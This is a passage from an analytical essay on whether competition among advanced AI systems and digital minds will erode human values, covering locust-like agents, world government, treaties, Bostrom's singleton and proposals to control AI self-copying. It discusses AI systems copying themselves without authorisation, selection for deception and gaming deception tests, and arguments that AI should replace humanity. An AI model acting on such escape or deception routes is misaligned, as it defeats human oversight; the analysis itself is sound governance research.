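Carlsmith's hardest case is a rival with what he calls locust-like values, which favour only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Such an agent would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, whereas a paper-clip maximiser would keep the galaxy to turn it into paper clips. Good agents can copy the paper-clip maximiser until the very end, but if they copy the locust-like agent, they may have nothing left to use.

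Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians would burn resources too, as long as they gained more than they lost. They would burn one galaxy to secure two, but unlike the Locusts, they would not burn one to secure only half a galaxy. The Eudaimonians are therefore at a disadvantage only where the burning is wasteful. They would also have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached, since there would be nowhere further to go.

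How much this disadvantage matters depends on how much speed the Locusts gain. Suppose that the two civilisations start ten light-years apart at the same time and that their probes can fly through each other's territory. If the Locusts are faster by one part in a trillion, the Eudaimonians still reach everything first in a region about ten trillion light-years across. Because space is expanding, most of that region is out of anyone's reach, so the two would divide the reachable universe almost equally. But if the Locusts are 1% faster, the region is only about 1,000 light-years across, roughly a hundredth of the width of our galaxy.

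The speed of light limits how much faster the Locusts can be. But if the Eudaimonians travelled at 99.9% of the speed of light, the Locusts could be almost 0.1% faster, which would leave the Eudaimonians a region about 10,000 light-years across. Shulman's conclusion therefore holds only if the two speeds are extremely close.

Negotiation would not solve this problem. A paper-clip maximiser would gladly agree to stop burning galaxies, since burning them leaves less material for paper clips, but a locust-like agent wants to burn galaxies. The locust-like agent would also be happy to continue an arms race, so its neighbours might have to keep building weapons unless resources are much easier to hold than to seize.

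Carlsmith concedes that it is slightly unfair to invent a rival with exactly the values that good agents would struggle to compete with. Real competition may never produce such an agent. But values can be partly locust-like, and selection may make them more so if agents that want power or money for its own sake gain even a small advantage over those that want it as a means.

### Time to think

Agents with good values may also want to work out what is good before they commit themselves. Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would put off projects such as settling space until it had thought carefully about its values. Toby Ord suggests a reflection of centuries or more, and William MacAskill perhaps a million years. Hanson (2021) rejects the proposal in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*.

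A delay of a million years is only one ten-thousandth of an expansion lasting ten billion years. If there is no rival, that is a small sacrifice to avoid a huge mistake. But a rival that left at once at close to the speed of light could settle our whole galaxy within those million years.

As a compromise, a civilisation could launch Shulman's probes immediately and tell them to obey orders sent later, which would let it claim territory while it was still thinking. This is flexible influence in Christiano's sense. It works only if the probes reliably wait for the orders and follow them, and a civilisation in a hurry has less time to make sure they will.

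Agents can also gain an advantage by not thinking about what they are doing. If the fastest way to grow causes a great deal of suffering, an agent that never asks about suffering will use that method, even if it would have been horrified to find out. Carlsmith counts this as a failure of strategy-stealing because a more careful agent will not copy the method.

### Limits on means

An agent that refuses to lie or steal even for a good cause has fewer strategies to choose from, like the law-abiding agent in Hendrycks's example. Christiano imagines 1% of agents threatening to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and he sees no way for the other 99% to copy the threat.

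A surprise attack creates a similar problem. One reader of Christiano's essay gave the example of a duel in which the slower gunman plans to steal the faster one's strategy of shooting first. Another replied that the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy was available from the start, not that anyone copy a move after seeing it. But that strategy was not available to someone who refuses on principle to shoot first.

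Moral limits can also be an advantage, because others are more willing to make agreements with agents they trust. Bad agents may have rules they refuse to break, too. Carlsmith is nevertheless cautious about relying on the success of liberal societies over the past hundred years, because a century is a small sample and technology may favour forms of government that nobody has tried yet.

### Whether competition rewards patience

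Christiano argued in 2013 that selection might even help people who care about the distant future. "What natural selection selects for is patience", he wrote. Patient investors save more and end up with a larger share of the wealth, and people who care about later generations may have more children. In Christiano's view, selection has favoured selfishness so far because animals don't plan far ahead and can't choose their offspring's values. Once agents can do both, he argues, kind and selfish agents will gather resources in much the same way, so selection will do little to favour the selfish ones. He also thinks people's wishes for the distant future are close to their moral ideals, so he expects the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

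In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) agrees that altruists who plan ahead may stay competitive, so selection might not eliminate altruism. But Tomasik doubts that they would outcompete everyone else. Companies and rich people with shorter horizons are also good strategists, and caring about events a million years away would not obviously help anyone take power from them. Selfish people may also become patient if they expect to live for billions of years. Much of today's kindness comes from emotions that evolved for other reasons, and selection might remove those emotions. Tomasik therefore guesses that the balance between selfishness and altruism will stay roughly as it is among powerful people today, with altruists in the minority.

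Fanatics can be patient too. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a paper on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, models this with the replicator equation,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

where xᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to group i, fᵢ is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the average rate. In one example, patient altruists start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. A group of fanatics starts at 0.2% and spreads at 1.8, while everyone else spreads at 1. The altruists' share rises to just over 20% and then falls as the fanatics take over. It is implausible that one fanatical group would always spread this fast, as the paper acknowledges. But it is also implausible that altruists would always spread faster than every such group. They may be slower to act as well, because they worry more about doing lasting harm.

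Hanson's frontier colonists are an extreme case of patience without altruism. They will make an investment no matter how long it takes to pay off, provided the return keeps up with the frontier, and they care about little else. We can therefore infer from selection for patience how far ahead the winners will plan, but not what they will want.

In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson predicts that our descendants will take much longer views than we do. But he thinks this makes competition more important, because small handicaps add up over time. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the next year but may not survive several decades. Hanson complains that people who say they care about the distant future mostly debate what they want from it and assume someone will keep competition under control. He thinks they should work out how to win, which may include cooperating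 with others. One reader replied that if competition is fierce enough, the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does now, so it makes more sense to focus on futures with weaker competition.

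## What could prevent a future shaped by competition

Assadi names three conditions that could weaken competition. A world government could ban practices that people dislike but that give an advantage. Many independent powers could agree to avoid those practices. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each power could ignore what its rivals do. None of these guarantees a chosen future, since a world government might never use its power for this purpose. But if all three are missing, Assadi finds it hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future.

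### World government

The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force within a territory. A world government would have this monopoly wherever people or their successors live, including in space. If it banned a profitable way of copying or redesigning minds, nobody could escape the ban by moving abroad, and no foreign rival could profit from the banned method.

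Assadi sees some support for this outcome in a long trend. Single cells came before animals, and animals before animal societies. Human bands grew into empires, and a few large powers now dominate a single world economy. The next step would be one power. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, so this extrapolation has no precedent.

National elites might hand over power voluntarily, but international bodies currently have only mild incentives to offer them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries use civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from countries it finds are seeking nuclear weapons, but it can't use force against them. A new religion or ideology might do more. In the year 600, someone predicting who would rule the Middle East and North Africa would have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed Islam, which did not exist yet.

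The other way to end competition is conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. If AI similarly accelerated growth in a single country that already had 15%, that country might end up with 95%. If several countries accelerated at about the same time, the balance of power might hardly change. Even a very large economic lead might not be enough for conquest. North Korea's output is about a twentieth of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than its output would suggest.

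A world government could also be worse than the competition it ended. Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan, Hanson's critic in the debate about emulations, who warns that a worldwide tyranny would have no free neighbours to show its rulers that life could be better. It could stop progress without falling behind anyone, and "Avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than one that bans only the changes that threaten the regime. Having no rivals would let a world government protect leisure and friendship from competition, but it would also mean that nobody outside could remove a tyrant.

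Hanson worries that a world government might decay. Organisms, firms, legal systems and software all tend to get worse with age, and competitors normally replace them, but a world government would have no competitors. If it broke up, competition would start again. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a thousandth of the time remaining if the Earth supports life for another billion years.

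### Agreements among many powers

Groups can also restrain themselves without a government above them, as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one place along every day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. The fishers monitored the system themselves. Countries have similarly restrained their use of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

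These cases were favourable to cooperation because fishers can see when another boat is in the wrong place, and the chemical industry had substitutes for CFCs. Powers that agreed to limit the copying of AI systems would give up something far more valuable, and they could break the agreement in secret.

Some agreements fail because leaders misjudge the situation, as in 1914, when they did not realise they were starting a total war. Assadi thinks AI advisers might reduce such mistakes. But perfectly rational powers can also fail to agree, for two reasons that Assadi takes from the political scientist James Fearon's work on war.

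One obstacle to a peaceful agreement is private information. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, a war would cost each of them 10, and the first country has a 60% chance of winning. The first country then expects to gain 50 from a war, and the second expects to gain 30. Both would prefer any division that gives the first country between 50 and 70 to war. But if the first country has a secret weapon that raises its chance to 85%, it expects to gain 75 from a war and will not accept less. The second country doesn't know about the weapon, so it offers at most 70. The first country could reveal the weapon, but then the second might find a defence against it.

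The other reason is that countries cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement. Suppose there is no secret weapon, and the first country peacefully gets 60% of the territory. If this raises its chance of winning a later war to 80%, it will expect 70 from that war and can demand at least 70 without fighting. The second country would then keep no more than 30, which is what it expects from fighting now, so it gains nothing from the original deal.

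Technology might help countries prove their strength and keep their agreements. Zero-knowledge proofs are cryptographic methods that let someone prove a claim without revealing anything else, so a country might one day prove how strong it is without exposing its weapons. Countries could also deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement by themselves.

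A 2015 programming contest showed how hard it might be to trust such machines. The organisers and the Nuclear Threat Initiative asked contestants to write disarmament inspection software that would look sound to experts but secretly give false results. The winning program changed how many bytes of a measurement it analysed, and so accepted an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. A country could have used such software to get credit for dismantling fake warheads.

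Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid these problems by showing one another their code. Assadi is not convinced, because rivals may learn little from a system's code if the system works like today's neural networks. No one can yet determine such a network's goals by inspecting it.

An agreement about copying would also need very frequent inspections. If a country secretly resumed copying and its population of digital minds doubled every week, that population would be about 1,000 times larger after ten weeks, long before an annual inspection. But every running copy needs a computer, and chips and power stations are much harder to double in a week, so inspectors would do better to count data centres than copies.

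Agreement would be easier if everyone wanted similar things. Assadi mentions that political opponents may disagree mostly about facts, which research could settle, and that moral views might converge as people reflect. Wealth might help too. People value each extra dollar less as they get richer, so rich countries may have less reason to fight over what their neighbours have. However, this is a fact about human psychology, and selection could change it by favouring locust-like agents that never have enough.

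### Strong defensive advantage

If resources are much easier to hold than to seize, a community can live as it likes without anyone else's consent. Distance protected some island foragers from farmers until ships improved. In space, distance might protect everyone, because an attacker would have to send its forces across many light-years, while those who had settled a region first could use a small part of its resources for defence.

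One reader of Carlsmith's published talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%. By that estimate, leaving locust-like agents entirely alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average, although the reader wanted precautions while the question was open. Carlsmith is surprised at how many people tell him they are confident about the answer.

His caution seems right, since nobody has experience of such wars. The most efficient structures in space might be enormous and unable to dodge, which would make them easy targets, and an attacker might want to destroy things instead of capturing them. Some physicists think empty space could collapse into a more stable state, and that the collapse would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If anyone could trigger this deliberately, even a very small group would be a danger to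 everyone, however good their defences were.

The estimated loss of 20% also seems too low, because defences protect only what somebody already holds. Locust-like agents could still take every unclaimed galaxy they reached first.

Assadi adds that in tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will completely separate groups of galaxies, making them safe from one another. Communities with other values could compete until then and enjoy the results afterward, like Shulman's Eudaimonians, if they were willing to give up a lot of consumption in the meantime.

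### A lower bound on the risk

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three conditions, it must be at least as likely as the absence of all three. Assadi writes this as a product:

P(E) ≥ P(no G) × P(no A | no G) × P(no D | no G and no A)

Here E is an evolutionary future, G a world government, A a strong agreement among many powers, and D a strong defensive advantage. The vertical line means "given that".

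Assadi doesn't propose any figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the chance that there will be no lasting world government is 60%. If there is none, the chance that there will be no strong agreement is 70%, and if both are missing, the chance that defence will have no strong advantage is 50%. Then

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21

so the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 21%. Someone who accepted the forum reader's estimate of 80% for defence would replace 0.5 with 0.2 and get about 8%. To get below 1%, a person would need to be about 80% confident of each condition in turn (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008), or almost certain of one of them. These probabilities assume that humanity survives and stays in control. If there is a 10% chance that it doesn't, 21% becomes about 19%.

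The bound assumes that nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future, but at least three other things could. If agents with good values can copy their rivals' strategies without giving up much, competition will leave the original mix of values roughly as it was. If a few long-range probes settle all of space, there may be too few generations for selection to have much effect. And technology may keep changing so fast that no set of practices has time to take over. Assadi suggests this is one reason many costly habits survive today, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, but expects the protection to end if technological progress stops.

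If something like this has a one-in-three chance of working when all three conditions are missing, the 21% falls to 14%. But the product also leaves out cases in which a condition holds and still fails, such as a world government that decays. If that happens in a tenth of the remaining 79% of cases, it adds about 8 percentage points, bringing the total to 22%. The two corrections nearly cancel out with these invented figures, but other figures could put the true probability well below the supposed minimum.

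A high risk would not by itself justify much effort to reduce it. Dafoe's term "value erosion" describes a lasting and drastic loss of what matters, caused by competition. Assadi measures how tractable it is as

P(value erosion) − P(value erosion | an effort to prevent it)

People who worry about value erosion tend to think that competition shapes history more than decisions do, so they should also doubt that their own decisions can prevent it. Even the best possible effort might reduce the risk only slightly, for example from 21% to 20%. This difficulty is real but not decisive, because we can coordinate across continents, unlike the Stone Age people who could not refuse farming.

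### Changing what is fit

Bostrom asks what people could do if they knew that competition would otherwise lead to one of his bleak scenarios. Stopping new ruthless types from arising would not be enough, because some exist already. People could instead use laws and taxes to change which types do well, since an agent's fitness depends partly on how its society is organised. For the same reason, Bostrom rejects the complaint that such policies help the weak and unfit.

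The simplest way for a government to prevent minds from breaking up into rented modules would be to ban them from outsourcing their functions. But it would lose all the work that modules do best. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise whole minds, so that outsourcing continues only where it brings the largest gains.

Suppose half of a country's wealth belongs to agents that only work, and their wealth grows by 5% per period. The other half belongs to agents that also enjoy themselves, and their wealth grows by 3%. Without any policy, the first group ends up with nearly everything. If the government takes a fifth of the first group's earnings and gives it to the second, both groups' wealth grows by 4% and their shares stay the same. The tax has to change with the gap between the two growth rates. If the first group finds a way to grow its wealth by 7%, a tax of a fifth is no longer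 enough to keep the shares equal.

The policy doesn't have to disadvantage every agent without feelings or hobbies, because Bostrom worries only about agents that leave conscious minds with less. Unconscious robots could be very useful to conscious minds, as many animals and plants are to people. Even if the robots owned a growing share of all resources, conscious minds could end up with more in total.

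He also considers whether a free market could keep such minds in existence, since people who want them to exist can pay for them. He gives three reasons for doubt. Powerful rivals might steal from these minds or get governments to pass laws that harm them. Their values might change over time. And if a million people would like such minds to exist in the distant future, each can leave the cost to the others, so too few contribute.

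### Why restraint in one place may fail

A country that adopts such a policy grows more slowly than a neighbour that does not. Suppose the country with the tax grows by 4% per period, and an equally large neighbour made up entirely of hard workers grows by 5%. After about 480 periods, the neighbour has 99% of their combined wealth. If a period is a week, as it might be for digital minds, this takes a little over nine years. The tax stops selection between agents within the first country, but selection continues between the two countries. The first country's leaders might foresee this and abolish the tax long before they fell behind.

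Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, so there is no higher level at which its policies could be selected against. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of the leading powers, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and includes its own means of enforcement. It would not need to interfere much in daily life, and could allow experiments as long as it could stop those that turned dangerous.

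Bostrom and Assadi therefore disagree less than it seems, because an alliance strong and lasting enough to meet Assadi's second condition would count as a singleton for Bostrom. They still differ about defence. With a strong enough defensive advantage, the country in the example could keep its tax for as long as it liked, but its share of the world's wealth would still fall towards zero, which Bostrom would count as a disaster.

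A war might also produce a singleton, even if nobody planned it for that purpose. Bostrom doubts that such a war would set all the ruthless agents against all the others. Both kinds would probably join various alliances, and advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently to one. The winning alliance would then include some agents that care about more than growth, and it could never abandon them. But reaching the same result without a war would be safer and use fewer resources.

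In space, a singleton would have to control colonies too far away to supervise. Bostrom proposes giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including a law that their descendants must have the same desire. This works only if goals survive many rounds of redesign. He adds that a singleton could delay settlement until it could guarantee this, but waiting would be safe only if there were no rivals from elsewhere. Assadi notes Lukas Finnveden's related point that the whole problem returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet.

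Carlsmith doubts that the necessary control would be as light as Bostrom hopes. Selection can act on individuals, companies, ideas and habits of mind, so it is unclear what controlling it everywhere would mean. A government might also have to stop new kinds of agent from growing before they became too strong. Carlsmith compares this to the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said one would overthrow him. People who ask for control tend to imagine the version they like best, but they might get a stagnant monopoly or a tyranny.

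Carlsmith nevertheless concludes that the best futures would require considerable control over competition, at least from locust-like agents. Banning only those agents would be far less oppressive than banning everything that might one day compete. The narrower ban would still be hard to enforce, because values can be partly locust-like and lawmakers would have to decide where to draw the line.

### Control over AI reproduction

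A singleton is a distant prospect, but Müller and his co-authors propose rules that governments could introduce now, before AI systems start to evolve freely. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, their main demand is that humans keep "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI systems. In the paper's abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, they propose restricting copying, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection so that it no longer favors deception.

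According to The Brighter Side of News, the researchers propose that a person approve every deployment and every attempt by an AI to run itself on other computers. Reviewers would check where adapters and merged models came from. Developers would routinely test for deception, which helps as long as the tests do not simply select for models that are good at passing them. The researchers also call for licences, audits, gradual releases and ways for people to override a system.

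*Robot Evolution*, an earlier paper, similarly proposed that robots reproduce only in one or a few central facilities. These could limit how many new robots appeared each day, test them before release and shut down all reproduction with a kill switch. Such control is easier with robots, which need parts and an assembly line, than with software, which needs only a computer. Nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

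Complete control is a very high standard. Suppose an approval system blocks 99.99% of unauthorised attempts by AI systems to copy themselves. After 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 63%, and after 50,000 it is over 99%. So the rules also need to include a way to deal with unauthorised copies.

Rana and Singh suggest three measures that would help. Each variant of an agent would carry a digital signature, which its developer could revoke if copies escaped. Computers that check signatures would then not run those copies, though other computers still could. No agent could rent cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision. Developers would also keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, adapters and merges, so investigators could trace which other systems had inherited a dangerous trait.

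People also disagree about whether such rules are already justified. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They compare the situation to the time before COVID-19, when scientists already knew all the plausible ways a new disease could jump from animals to people, and stricter regulation could have made such jumps less likely.

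Boudry is open to regulating AI, as governments do with dangerous research on viruses, but thinks the principle is biased against new technology and perhaps incoherent. Bans and heavy regulation carry their own risks, which are left out if a rule covers only the risks of going ahead. But the declaration calls only for cost-effective measures. Lineage records and required approval for self-copying seem to meet that standard fairly easily, since they would cost little compared with the possible damage. A worldwide halt to AI development would need a much stronger argument.

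### What governments have proposed so far

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared warnings about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). These measures could slightly reduce the problem of private information, but the agreement does not address the problem of commitment because it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Some of the strongest competitors are also missing, as the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

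Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for more. He called on countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). In September, some technology executives had already urged the UN to act (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Such a framework, so far only proposed, could become the strong agreement that Assadi has in mind, but only if the major powers joined it and inspectors could check what they did.

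The proposals in the US Congress are stricter but cover only one country. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (ABC News, 2026, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*). Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). That month, Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*).

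In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Of the three November proposals, this comes closest to what Müller and his co-authors want, because it would restrict how AI systems produce new variants. But it would not restrict copying, so an AI barred from improving itself could still spread, and its descendants could still vary through fine-tuning by users or the notes that agents leave for one another.

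Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as recursive self-improvement. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, and AIDE² rewrote an agent's software without changing the model inside it. A broad definition would ban much of AI companies' daily work, while a narrow one might miss the most important steps. A US law would leave developers in other countries free to continue, so Bostrom's argument about local restraint applies, though perhaps not immediately. As long as American companies are ahead, the United States could pause for a while without falling behind and use that time to negotiate with other countries.

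## Whether an evolved future would be good

Every way of restraining competition slows growth, reduces freedom or raises the risk of tyranny. How much of this harm is worth accepting depends on how good the future would be if nobody restrained competition.

### The argument from past progress

One reason for optimism is that evolution began with molecules that copied themselves and, without anyone planning it, produced creatures that feel, think and care for one another. Stopping evolution at the jellyfish, to protect what was good about jellyfish, would have prevented music, medicine and friendship. Human culture has continued the trend. As Assadi notes, most people today are richer, healthier and better educated than nearly everyone who ever lived. On this view, people who expect such a process to turn bad need to explain why it would do so now.

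Bostrom's reply about luck applies here. Suppose that under one hypothesis, life leads to intelligent beings on 90% of the planets where it begins, and under another, on only 0.1%. Under either, anyone who wonders which is true will look back on a long run of success, so seeing such a run doesn't favour either hypothesis. This is an observation selection effect, like judging the safety of an operation by asking only the patients who survived it.

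Some philosophers, however, count a person's own existence as evidence for whichever hypothesis predicts more observers. By that rule, the record would favour the first hypothesis by 900 to 1, so Bostrom's reply depends on a disputed question about probability.

The selection effect also covers only the events that had to happen before anyone could ask the question. People could still ask it if science and medicine had made no progress in the last 10,000 years. Recent progress is therefore better evidence, but it comes from a period of wealth and rapid technological change that may not last. When competition was stronger, it spread farming even though farming made people less healthy. Evolution has also produced parasites as well as friendship. The record shows that evolution can produce good things, but Bostrom asks whether it will keep doing so when minds are easy to copy and take apart,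 as none have been in the past.

### Fitness and worth

Bostrom rejects the bolder optimistic view that whatever wins deserves to win. He doubts that many people would say this openly, but he suspects that some are influenced by related ideas, such as deference to the natural order. He gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but their victory would not be good.

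Fitness also depends on circumstances in a way that moral worth does not. For example, Bostrom's proposed tax on outsourcing might make whole minds the fitter type without making them morally better.

It is more plausible that fitness and goodness are correlated, as Assadi allows, so that the fittest future would at least be fairly good. The value lost if the correlation is imperfect depends on how much better the best futures are than the merely good ones.

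Suppose a million futures are possible, and their fitness and goodness both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.8. The best future would then be about 4.9 standard deviations better than average. Competition selects the fittest future, which is typically only 0.8 × 4.9 ≈ 3.9 standard deviations better than average. If each standard deviation adds the same amount of value, the fittest future has 80% of the best one's advantage over the average. But if each standard deviation makes a future ten times as valuable, the fittest future is worth only about a tenth as much as the best, or less than half a percent as much if the correlation is 0.5.

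Assadi thinks possible futures differ enormously in value, partly because so many beings could one day live. Value erosion could therefore be a catastrophe even if the resulting world were better than nothing.

Bostrom's regret about resources lost to agents that only want to grow rests on similar reasoning. If gentler agents kept our galaxy and lost billions of others, their own lives might be as good as ever, but the good lives they could have supported elsewhere would never exist.

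Both arguments assume that it matters a great deal whether possible good lives come into existence. Some people think morality is about improving the lives of whoever exists, not about creating more happy people. They will see much less to regret in a lost galaxy, though they can still object if competition makes life worse for those who exist.

### What a locust world might contain

Carlsmith thinks people may underrate even the world he fears most, in which competition constantly favours agents that want power and growth for their own sake. He later regretted calling them locusts, because the word suggests mindless pests. To spread between the stars, they would have to build spacecraft, solve new problems and outwit intelligent rivals, so they would keep learning.

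The competing agents might also be conscious. If any mind that can reflect on itself and model the world around it is conscious, a world of very intelligent competitors would be full of conscious minds. Such a world might be varied too. A universe of paper clips seems bleak partly because it is the same everywhere, whereas competitors who keep inventing new strategies might be as diverse as the species in a rainforest.

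Carlsmith is less hopeful about other goods. Pleasure might accompany getting what one wants, but he finds this harder to believe. A gazelle is beautiful partly because it is built to run, but missiles are also built for a purpose and are not very beautiful. Cooperation is often advantageous, but kindness to the weak may not be.

A listener at Carlsmith's talk suggested that such a world might contain valuable things that no one has thought of yet. Carlsmith answered that any particular good thing is unlikely to appear by accident, unless something connects it with power. The French priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin believed in such a connection. He saw evolution as a movement towards God and, in Carlsmith's telling, held that an asteroid could not wipe out humanity, because that would spoil the story.

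Carlsmith suggests that people might feel about such a world roughly as they feel about nature, which some love and others find horrifying. The world would still have wars and might contain a great deal of suffering. He considers a terrible outcome likely enough that we should not simply let competition run. His list of goods is a reply to the claim that a locust world must be worthless, but it doesn't address how much better the world could have been, which Assadi would ask.

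### Successors worthier than ourselves

Other optimists care less about whether human goods survive, because they expect something better to replace us. One of the best known is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and reward. In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he described AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and said people should embrace it with courage and pride. At an earlier event, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that they might become our successors.

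According to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity.

Effective accelerationism, a movement that formed online in 2022, advocates advancing technology as fast as possible. Its founders argued from physics that the universe favours forms of life and civilisation that capture and use more energy.

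None of this shows that replacement would be good. Being inevitable doesn't make an event good, as with an earthquake, and neither does releasing energy quickly, as with a forest fire. Sutton's point about slavery is more serious, since mistreating AI systems that have feelings and interests would be wrong. But people can treat others well without giving them the whole future, and they can choose not to create minds they would have to suppress.

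The philosopher Derek Shiller gave a more careful argument in a 2017 paper, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*:

1. It is wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, for example by continuing to heat the climate.
2. If so, we should also be willing to make small sacrifices that would greatly benefit future generations.
3. We will one day be able to build conscious minds with whatever abilities and feelings we choose.
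4. These minds could have much better lives than humans, and use fewer resources.
5. The decent thing to do is therefore to leave our resources to them and let humanity die out.

The step from avoiding harm to creating benefit depends on the fact that our choices affect who will exist. Climate policy, for example, affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different policies lead to different people. Someone born in a hot world can't complain that we made their life worse, because they would not have existed otherwise. If it is still wrong to heat the climate, it must be because we should not choose a future with lower well-being over one with higher well-being. Shiller argues that this also gives us a reason to choose artificial successors if they would be happier.

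He does not propose forcing or killing anyone. Each human generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating such beings could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after ours end.

Shiller answers the objection that human flaws give life depth by saying that designers could give artificial people whatever flaws are worth having, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery. He also thinks it would be easier to start again than to improve humans through medicine, because evolution did not make our bodies easy to fix. If humans are valuable for the sake of diversity, he would keep a few small communities of them.

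Even with these replies, his argument doesn't account for how few resources human extinction would free up. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so successors who could use the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet to us. The argument is strongest if the successors have to live on Earth too.

Shiller's argument also favors designed successors over evolved ones. He blames evolution for our cruelty and our failing bodies, because it promoted our ancestors' survival rather than their well-being. If artificial people went on to compete and redesign themselves, selection could bring back similar faults. He says his reasons apply to every later generation, not just the first, so someone who accepts his argument should want to protect those generations from uncontrolled competition. They should also want to wait until designers can reliably choose a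 mind's character, which isn't yet possible with trained neural networks.

Shiller notes that readers can treat the conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. But his argument still makes it difficult to hold that successors would be worse simply because they are machines.

### Values that change with every generation

Hanson argues that people who fear AI with strange values often fear change itself. Every generation's values have been replaced to some extent. Foragers would have disliked much about farming life, and medieval farmers would be shocked by how we live. Our descendants would eventually differ greatly from us even if nobody ever built an AI. Parents, churches and governments have tried to control what later generations want, but they have only partly succeeded, often doing great harm in the process. Hanson thinks we should accept that our descendants will differ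 from us, as our ancestors had to.

This is a good argument against demanding that our values last unchanged, but our approval of past changes is weaker evidence than it seems, because people judge the past by values that those changes gave them. If the defenders of slavery had won every argument and war, their descendants might now regard that history as progress too.

The speed of change also matters. If each generation keeps 95% of what the previous one valued, about 60% of the original values remain after ten generations, and about 0.6% after 100. A hundred generations take humans 2,500 years, but digital minds that redesign themselves every week would go through them in less than two, which leaves little time to notice a mistake.

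Human values have also changed within limits. People in every society have had much the same brain, and most have loved their children and feared pain. Artificial minds might share none of this. Hanson could answer that they will inherit a great deal from us because their makers train them on human culture. But they might later lose inherited traits that do not help them compete, as the decay of unselected traits in Hintze's lineages suggests.

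### The moral cost of fixing values

Preventing change has its own dangers. In 1787 John Adams, later US president, predicted that the institutions Americans were creating would last for thousands of years. He warned that "if they set out wrong, they will never be able to return", except by accident. The constitution drafted that year protected slavery, which took a civil war to end. If an AI system had perfectly enforced the founders' values, there might have been no way to end slavery.

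We probably have some moral blind spots too, and because we don't know what they are, we can't keep them out of whatever gets locked in. Assadi counts a future as chosen even if only some group of people chose its AI systems' goals, so a chosen future could preserve that group's mistakes for everyone else. Bostrom wants to control evolution but also says that a "fossilized" society without experiments or change would be undesirable. Carlsmith compares the danger to guilds and monopolies that prevent anyone from trying a better method.

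Open competition seems to avoid this, since nobody has to decide which values are right and no group can keep its position without earning it. But competition also closes off options. It removes values that make their holders less competitive, whether or not those values are mistaken, and extinct lineages can't return. If technology stopped advancing, the most competitive way of life might last as long as any dictatorship. For example, competition would not end slavery in a society that grew faster than its neighbours.

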